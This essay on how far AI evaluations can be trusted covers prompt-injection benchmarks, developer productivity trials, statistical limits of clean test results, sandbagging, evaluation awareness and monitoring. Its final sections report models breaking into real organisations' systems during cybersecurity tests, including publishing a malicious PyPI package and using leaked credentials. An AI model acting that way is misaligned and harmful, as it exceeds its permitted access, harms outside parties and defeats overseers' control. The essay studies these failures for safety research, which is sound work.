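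Nobody has yet run an equally good check for prompt injection. AgentDojo and InjecAgent should agree, but Wang and colleagues had results on both for only five models, and nearly every model in Li and colleagues' data scored zero on InjecAgent. Other evidence suggests that even within this narrow topic, a model's relative vulnerability depends on the attacker's aim. *On Task, Off Track* also tested attacks whose goal was close to the user's task. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Sol was the second most vulnerable of the seven models when the attacker wanted a merely incorrect result (13.7% of first attempts succeeded), but among the three least vulnerable when the attacker wanted a harmful one (2.1%).

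The setting makes an even larger difference. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that all 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The claim that the model "resists prompt injection" is therefore true for the coding environment but badly misleading for the graphical interface.

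A model's capability also doesn't fully determine how well it resists prompt injection. In a large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, although both models score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

Both readings are partly right, but the second has the more important consequence. Better tests would remove the faults in R-Judge, but refusal, resistance to hijacking and rule-following under pressure would still be different properties. If so, the formula for the effective number of methods does not apply to a mixed set of safety benchmarks, because it assumes that they all estimate the same quantity. Averaging their scores produces a composite whose ranking depends on how much weight each property gets, not a better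 estimate of a model's "true safety".

If one model does better than another on every property, it ranks higher overall however the properties are weighted. With the AgentDojo column reversed, Claude Opus 4.6 behaved more safely than Grok 4.20 on all four of Li and colleagues' benchmarks, and on three of them by a wide margin. Most pairs are less clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, completed fewer harmful tasks than Kimi K2.5 but broke rules more often to reach its targets. Which of the two is safer depends on whether the buyer worries more about malicious users or about an agent that breaks rules.

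### Two companies test each other's models

Researchers can also check whether different evaluators agree. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies compared the results with those of their own models.

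A competitor's tests avoid some errors that a developer's own tests may have. The developer may have trained its model, deliberately or not, to do well on the tests it uses every week, and it has a commercial reason to interpret doubtful cases in the model's favor.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results partly agree. Anthropic found that o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most of its simulated scenarios, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. So both companies found o3 at least as resistant to misuse as Claude. Anthropic's result is more persuasive because it went against the company's interest.

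The models ranked differently on other properties. The Claude models did well in OpenAI's tests of whether a model gives a developer's instructions priority over a user's. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Whether that counts for or against Claude depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

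The two companies' methods still shared errors. Both relied heavily on artificial scenarios and on language models as graders, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test could mislead both companies. They also mostly tested different behaviours, so misuse is one of the few areas where their results can confirm each other. With six models in all, even a strong correlation between the companies' rankings could easily be chance, as it was for the seven models in Wang and colleagues' early comparison.

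## Do benchmark findings match what happens in real work?

Field evidence, which comes from people doing their actual jobs, avoids most of the errors that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of each other's models had in common. Some researchers time people working with and without AI, and others analyse records of what employees ask models to do and how often the models succeed. The tasks come from the work itself, and developers can't have trained a model on a problem that has only just come up.

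Real work is also less tidy than most benchmark tasks. Its goals may change along the way, as Lee notes, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. If a benchmark and a field study still support the same conclusion, their agreement is unlikely to come from an error they share.

Field studies have their own limitations, though. They are slow, so the models are often out of date by the time results appear. The studies are also small, because skilled people's time is expensive. People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and participants misjudge how much AI helps them.

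### Developers with and without AI

The best-known field experiment is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%, so a survey would have wrongly found that AI sped them up.

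That is a reason for caution with other self-reports. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal OpenAI poll preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The answers show that the researchers value the model highly, but they don't measure how much faster the researchers work with it.

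The slowdown in METR's trial was consistent with the benchmarks of the time. Lee puts the time horizon of o1, released in December 2024, at 40 minutes. That figure is for self-contained tasks that the model does alone, whereas the trial measured whether AI speeds up someone who already knows the project. AI may not speed that person up even if the time horizon is correct.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, involving 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives separate estimates for returning and new developers.

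| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10 developers) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47 developers) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these estimates, because the trial was missing the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If AI saves 60% of the time on tasks that make up 30% of a developer's work, and 10% on the rest, it saves 25% overall, but a developer who submits only the rest will show a saving of 10%.

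METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they could not easily say how long each had taken. Errors in those times could raise or lower the estimate.

There is better evidence for a change since early 2025 than for the size of the current gain. The returning developers' result is about 2.3 standard errors from the original result, if we treat the two estimates as independent, but only about 1.4 from zero. The comparison is rough because six of the original 16 developers did not return. If those six were the keenest users of AI, the true change is larger. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

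An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to account for the missing tasks and developers and finds a speedup of about 20%. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large speedup, so the figure illustrates how much selection could matter and is not a best guess.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this type of trial has become unreliable. One alternative is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer keen AI users would volunteer. METR is also considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would solve the selection problem but make the trial less realistic.

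### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Writing code quickly is of little use if the code is not good enough to keep. In open-source projects, maintainers review each proposed change and decide whether to accept it. A change can pass every automated test and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or break something the tests do not cover.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a March 2026 note by METR, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes. METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. At that rate, a model that passes 80% of the tasks would produce acceptable code for only about 40%.

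Maintainers' judgments are also noisy. When METR showed them human-written changes that the projects had accepted, they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a 51% approval rate, for example, counts as 75%. The finding that about half fail already includes this correction.

The agents also could not revise their work after criticism, as human contributors normally can, so the study probably understates what an agent could get accepted with a little guidance. Approval rates were higher for newer models than for older ones, but they appear to have risen more slowly than test scores. METR considers this difference only suggestive. The study is strong evidence against treating a test score as the share of work an agent can finish, but much weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving.

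Some benchmarks now use the stricter standard. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in a November comparison by Anthropic. The difference between this score and one on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show the effect of the stricter standard alone, because the tasks also differ.

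### Tasks that need judgement

Maintainers review changes that have a definite purpose, but in research, choosing the purpose is often the hardest part. For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

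Results on checkable tasks kept improving. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Results on less checkable tasks probably differ partly because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm.

METR's graded ratings show some progress on judgement, which a count of useful designs would miss because it is still zero. A year ago every model was "clearly below the bar" on designing evaluations, and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". But the distance between two such labels can't be measured, so nobody can use them to calculate a doubling time or say when models will produce designs that METR would use. There are also few judgement tasks. To interpret the count of zero, we would want to know how many designs by people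 the same researchers would have accepted, just as METR needed the 68% to interpret the maintainers' decisions.

Other evidence supports this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which researchers led by a Princeton University team gave agents the main questions of two AI papers that had not yet been published. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' human authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Some of the agents' ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped them after trying them on poor or invented data. When criticised, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and both stopped before spending half of their budget for model use.

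Two papers are a tiny sample. Even if 70% of agents' papers were acceptable, both would be rejected in about one case in eleven. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents' logs are more informative than the verdicts because they show decisions that were bad regardless of a reviewer's taste.

OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account of their own work. Infobae reports that pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers may overrate their own contributions, but that bias would not affect how METR scores evaluation designs or how two authors judge a paper. Because these sources agree, it is fairly safe to conclude that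 models in 2026 were weaker at research judgement than at checkable work, and that the weakness was shrinking in at least some areas.

### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that benchmark charts are badly misleading about both AI's current abilities and their growth. He uses records from OpenAI and Google of how often agents succeed at tasks that employees give them, sorted by how long the tasks would take a person. From these he estimates an 80% time horizon for real work of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as high for Google (roughly six hours) and 33 times as high for OpenAI (roughly nine hours).

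OpenAI published two reports with the main title *Research acceleration* in 2026, one in September and one in November. For the first, an AI classifier judged whether each request had succeeded. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

In October, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of three-hour tasks. That is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of METR's chart, which implies that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person a week. The implications for Naam's argument depend on how each set of figures was produced.

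### Do the two horizons measure the same thing?

The estimates are based on different people's time. METR's hours measure how long a task takes someone new to the project, and an OpenAI researcher who knows the code may need far less. Naam mentions that METR expected this difference to be as large as tenfold. If it is, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps shrink to about threefold and fourfold.

Naam's comparison also estimates the benchmark horizon indirectly, by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A ten-point error would change the result fourfold. METR's own chart shows an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Compared with that figure, the gaps are 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google. Employees had newer models by autumn, so this comparison understates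 the gaps.

Faulty requests shorten an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. If 10% of employees' requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on much shorter tasks. With METR's logistic curve and a slope like the one in OpenAI's October data, the 80% horizon would be almost three times too short and the 50% horizon 1.4 times too short. Naam corrects for faulty requests at OpenAI, but the correction is large and depends on an estimate of how common they are.

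The scoring also differs, because a benchmark has fixed rules for success, while in September OpenAI relied on the classifier and left out uncertain outcomes. If a quarter of the outcomes were uncertain, a reported rate of 46% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 60%.

Some differences from benchmarks make agents look better in the company data. Employees choose what to delegate and can step in when an agent goes wrong. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. That direction is an essential part of the claim, given how often people had to step in.

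The two horizons are different quantities, so the ratio of 33 or 41 between them does not show that either is wrong. But the gap does show that readers cannot assume, as many do, that an agent with a benchmark horizon of several hours will reliably do several hours of a particular company's work.

The success rate also varies greatly with the type of work. At OpenAI it was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Communication tasks reached 69% and analysis 58% between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A company deciding what to hand over to agents should therefore look at the success rate for that kind of task, because a single time horizon for all real work would also be misleading.

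### Is real-world progress slower?

Naam also claims that the horizon for real work grows much more slowly than the benchmark trend, so the gap widens. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't be used to test this. OpenAI's data can, but the answer depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. The estimates in the table come from fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

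| Horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% success, if March's 13% had been 14% | 9 minutes | 16 minutes | 8 months |

Growth looks very slow at 80% success, as Naam argues, but at 50% the doubling time is five months, not far from the 3.6 months that METR finds on its own tasks. The 80% estimate is also fragile because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Changing one of the four success rates by one percentage point cuts the 80% doubling time from 19 months to 8, but the 50% doubling time only from 5 months to 4.3. Naam may have had more of OpenAI's data, but an 80% horizon of a few minutes is a poor basis for a growth rate if it comes mainly from results on long tasks.

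Faisal reports Naam's finding that the gap between the benchmark-based estimate and the real-work horizon has roughly tripled since June. Even if the real-work horizon did not grow at all between June and October, the benchmark-based estimate would have to double every two and a half months to triple the gap, which is faster than METR's measured trend. Unless the real-work horizon shrank, part of the widening must come from the extrapolated curve that Naam uses for comparison. That is a fair criticism of forecasters who rely on such curves, but it does not show that the measured trend is wrong.

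OpenAI warns that some of the recorded improvement could come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve serving code, and never improved at either. If researchers delegated only serving code in March, but by October 39% of their requests were for monitoring and the rest for serving code, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46%. A shift that large within one range of task lengths seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for a good part of the gain. However, in September OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. If these are harder in ways that their length does not capture, the figures understate the improvement.

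Success rates at both task lengths rose by more than 20 points in seven months, and METR's horizons rose over the same period. Naam's criticism therefore doesn't undermine the claim that agents are getting better at research work. It is still unclear whether they are improving more slowly at this work than on benchmarks, and OpenAI could help settle that by publishing success rates for a fixed mix of tasks.

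### Novices in the laboratory

Safety evaluators want to know whether AI could help an untrained person do dangerous biological work, but most of their tests use written questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use models with novices who had only the internet. On biology tasks done at a computer, those with models were about four times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9).

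The difference was much smaller in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI, and both groups could use the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With only nine successes, that comparison is imprecise. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the group without AI to 6 points in favour of the group with it, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. Results on the individual tasks suggest some benefit, as the group with AI did better on four of five. On the task with the largest difference, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but that difference could still be due to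 chance. Pooling the tasks, Active Site estimates that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Even the top of that interval is well below the fourfold gain on written tasks. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but an evaluator cannot assume that a large gain on written tasks means an equally large gain in the laboratory. Even with a correct written answer, a beginner may be unable to carry it out by hand. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with the models available then, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so it is weak evidence of how much AI could help a novice today.

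## When does failing to find a danger count as evidence of safety?

Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule out a large one. Like any evaluation that finds no danger, the trial is strong evidence of safety only if it was likely to reveal a danger that existed.

A single success without cheating shows that a model can do a task, while a failure shows only that this test did not draw the ability out. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's Cooling Tower simulation. If its true success rate is 30%, evaluators who stopped after two attempts would have seen only failures about half the time.

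A clean result can still be informative. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their test would reveal that ability 80% of the time if it exists. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the test would reveal the ability only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%.

### Zero harmful acts in a thousand trials

For questions about behaviour, evaluators usually want to know how often a model does something harmful. Suppose it does so with probability p in each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without a harmful act is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the trials leave open, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

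(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Independent trials without a harmful act | Highest rate left open | Harmful acts in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

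The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But a thousand clean trials cannot distinguish a model that never does harm from one that would do it 3,000 times in a million uses.

The evidence is even weaker when trials resemble each other. Suppose the thousand trials consist of 50 scenarios, each run 20 times. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the evaluators effectively have only 50 trials, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 6%. In less extreme cases, the formula for correlated methods also applies to repeated runs. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, each set of 20 runs counts as about 1.9 independent trials, so the thousand trials count as about 95 and the bound is about 3%. Strong correlation is realistic, since models usually got the same result each time they attempted one of METR's tasks.

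The bound also covers only the mix of situations in the test. Suppose a trap arises in one out of 20,000 uses, and a model acts harmfully in 80% of those cases. A thousand randomly chosen trials would show no harm about 96% of the time, yet a million uses would produce about 40 harmful acts. For rare dangers, guessing the right situation helps far more than running more trials, because an evaluator who built the trap deliberately would have an 80% chance of seeing the problem in a single trial.

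### What "the model cannot do it" assumes

Claims about ability have a similar problem. Evaluators need at least four assumptions to get from a failed test to the conclusion that the model cannot do the task.

1. The elicitation was good enough. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, at 2 hours and 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold the estimate was below an hour, on a slightly different set of tasks. Evaluators who tried only Codex would have badly underrated the model. The token allowance matters too. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a still larger budget would probably have changed little.

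2. The model did not underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a model to look for sandbagging or refusals in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubts that this will last and expects it to break down just when it matters most.

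3. The tasks represent the danger. Many safety tests consist of a single message, but people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually. A model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth, according to Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations, which Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, summarises.

4. Nobody will find a better way to use the model later. A developer can disclose the techniques it knows, but not those that nobody has invented yet. If a company controls access to a model, it can test again when better tools appear and restrict the model if necessary. It cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

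All four have to hold. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 66%.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, hardly affects conclusions from demonstrated ability. A model that takes over a simulated network has the skill to do so whether or not it suspects a test. Conclusions from failures are less secure, because a model that recognises a test can deliberately underperform. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily identify METR's tasks as tests.

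Evaluation awareness weakens conclusions about behaviour most, because evaluators want to know how the model acts when it believes its actions have real consequences. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of them. Only 100 of 1,000 clean trials are then evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is 3% instead of 0.3%. In practice, evaluators do not know what share of tests the model recognises, because it may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its argument about misalignment.

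The bias can also make a model behave worse in tests than in real use. A model that thinks a situation is fake may conclude that nobody can get hurt, and then do things it would otherwise refuse. Evaluators therefore cannot simply assume that models behave worse in real use and add a safety margin.

### Arguing from a wide margin

A flawed test of ability can still support a safe conclusion if the measured ability is far below the dangerous level, because the measurement could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. METR argued this way about OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later.

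The two dangers METR considered were AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast and rogue replication, in which a model acquires the resources to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down. GPT-5's measured 50% time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In the later report, METR considers even a 20-hour horizon too low for either danger. That is almost nine times GPT-5's horizon, so the conclusion about GPT-5 would have held even if the estimate had been too low by a factor of eight.

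For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calculated how much the known errors mattered:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting cheating attempts as successes | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | about 5 hours 15 minutes |

The two changes together roughly double the estimate. Even the upper end of the 95% interval for the last row, 17.4 hours, is below 20. Leaving out the faulty tasks lengthened GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so that error was shared.

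The test also had to be able to detect a more dangerous model. To check this, METR combined the best result any model had achieved on each task into a single hypothetical agent, which had a horizon of about 10 hours. This is a generous estimate of the test's range, because the hypothetical agent benefits from every lucky attempt. But it suggests that the test would have clearly distinguished a model with a horizon of five or six hours from one with less than three.

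### What METR had to take from OpenAI

Some of the assumptions concern things that only the developer knows. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a new "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the measurements were not misleading. They covered the abilities OpenAI expected, the pressures in training, elicitation, and what the model had access to. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of the answers:

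- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had not trained the model directly to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The abilities that METR measured fitted the trend expected from the growth in training compute.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

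OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about how fast its models might improve. METR did not verify any of these statements, and OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust oversight.

METR could check for sandbagging itself, at least in part. It found no sign of sandbagging in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, but only 31 of them came from the machine-learning tasks that count towards the time horizon. METR screened these 31 with a monitor based on GPT-5, which had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test. If that rate carries over, the 31 clean transcripts provide about as much evidence as 24 checked by a perfect monitor, and the model could still have sandbagged in up to about 12% of attempts.

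If the model deliberately failed 12% of its attempts, chosen at random, its true horizon would be only about 1.4 times the measured one, which is well within the margin. A model that deliberately failed only the longest tasks could hide more of its ability. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the results matched OpenAI's expectations and other benchmarks, and because the model was too unreliable for sophisticated deception.

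### From the test to the danger

The conclusion also had to cover models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months. METR extrapolated from the past growth in the horizons of OpenAI's models and allowed for OpenAI using a similar model internally 60 days before release. It used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting forecasts, which was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. Other reasonable extrapolations mostly stayed below 20 hours. METR excluded sudden breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power from this forecast, so the conclusion about future models was weaker than the one about GPT-5.

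Finally, METR had to explain why a 20-hour time horizon would not be enough. Part of the reason is that people would still have to check the work. If reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time a person would have needed to write it, AI cannot speed up that work tenfold. METR also argued that agents generally do better on its tasks than in messy real settings. For example, agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made disastrous mistakes when running a vending machine. If METR is right, the time horizon overstates the relevant ability, and the margin is wider than it looks.

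That last step depends on judgement, since nobody had seen a model cause either danger. METR set its level of concern by reasoning about the work involved, so the level is uncertain too. But the margin is almost ninefold, so the conclusion would still hold if the measurement and the level of concern were each off by a factor of two in the dangerous direction.

### How the margin shrinks

A margin of 3.1 doublings lasts about 22 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 11 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR currently estimates. An undetected twofold error removes one doubling. METR's revision of its tasks in early 2026 lengthened GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, which would cut its margin from almost ninefold to under sixfold.

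By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. If its true horizon were 1.7 times that estimate, it would reach the 20-hour mark, and the confidence interval extends to 66 hours. A measurement this imprecise was good enough to clear GPT-5, but not to clear Opus 4.6 by the same standard. Once a model passes 20 hours, this argument for its safety no longer works, but that doesn't show the model is dangerous, because METR never said that danger begins there.

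Results on the hardest tasks changed just as quickly. In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of two software projects that METR estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. GPT-5 had also failed both. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that agents could recreate complex programs, including some that would take a person weeks, without seeing the source code.

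Tests that models pass cannot support a claim that the models are incapable. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research had reached their ceiling by August 2026. Anthropic still rated the risk from such automation as low, but less confidently than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

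### METR's review of the case against misalignment

When a model is capable enough to do serious harm, the argument for its safety has to rest on what it would choose to do and whether anyone would stop it. Anthropic tried to make that argument in the same August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. It raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

The report presents a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four arguments support the second claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

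If each of four independent arguments divided the odds of hidden misalignment by three, together they would divide the odds by 81. But if models can hide misalignment from Anthropic's tests, the evidence from earlier and current models could be wrong for the same reason, and the combined factor would be smaller than 81.

METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think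 that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without examining the models or the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

Anthropic and METR therefore agreed on the rating but not on how strong the evidence was. METR relied mostly on what remained of the capability margin, and that support weakens with each more capable model, even if the models' alignment gets no worse. A reader who looks only at the rating may instead think that Anthropic's tests had shown the models to be well aligned.

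METR has changed what it asks companies for. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes to examine incidents inside a company, whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, and whether the company's agents could do serious harm undetected. It would also measure how much AI speeds up the company's research.

### Four incidents that testing did not predict

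In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic describes four incidents:

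- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it realised that its target was real.
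- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

Anthropic first described three of these incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). It thought then that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong because the explanation relied on what the models said they believed.

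Meanwhile, researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

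The same method showed that one instance of good behaviour proves little. When the researchers re-ran the internal research model from the point where it had stopped its attack, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 96% chance of including none of the six runs. The search missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the wider search works, but it could still have missed unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

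### What the re-enactments predict

Anthropic's tests before release showed no sign of misalignment this severe. None included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. After the incidents, Anthropic built such an exercise, with a simulated internet, and ran each model through it 150 times. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 committed at least one severely harmful act in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The behaviour was rare in the transcripts because models seldom faced this situation, and evaluators could produce it easily once they knew what to build.

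The rates do not predict how often the newer models would do this in real use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke harmful acts and nobody knows how often such impossible tasks occur outside tests. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 may have seen through an unconvincing simulation, in which case their actions are less worrying. Or they may have been looking for an excuse, as Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 was in the original incident. The re-enactment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and evaluators cannot safely test them by letting a model attack real companies.

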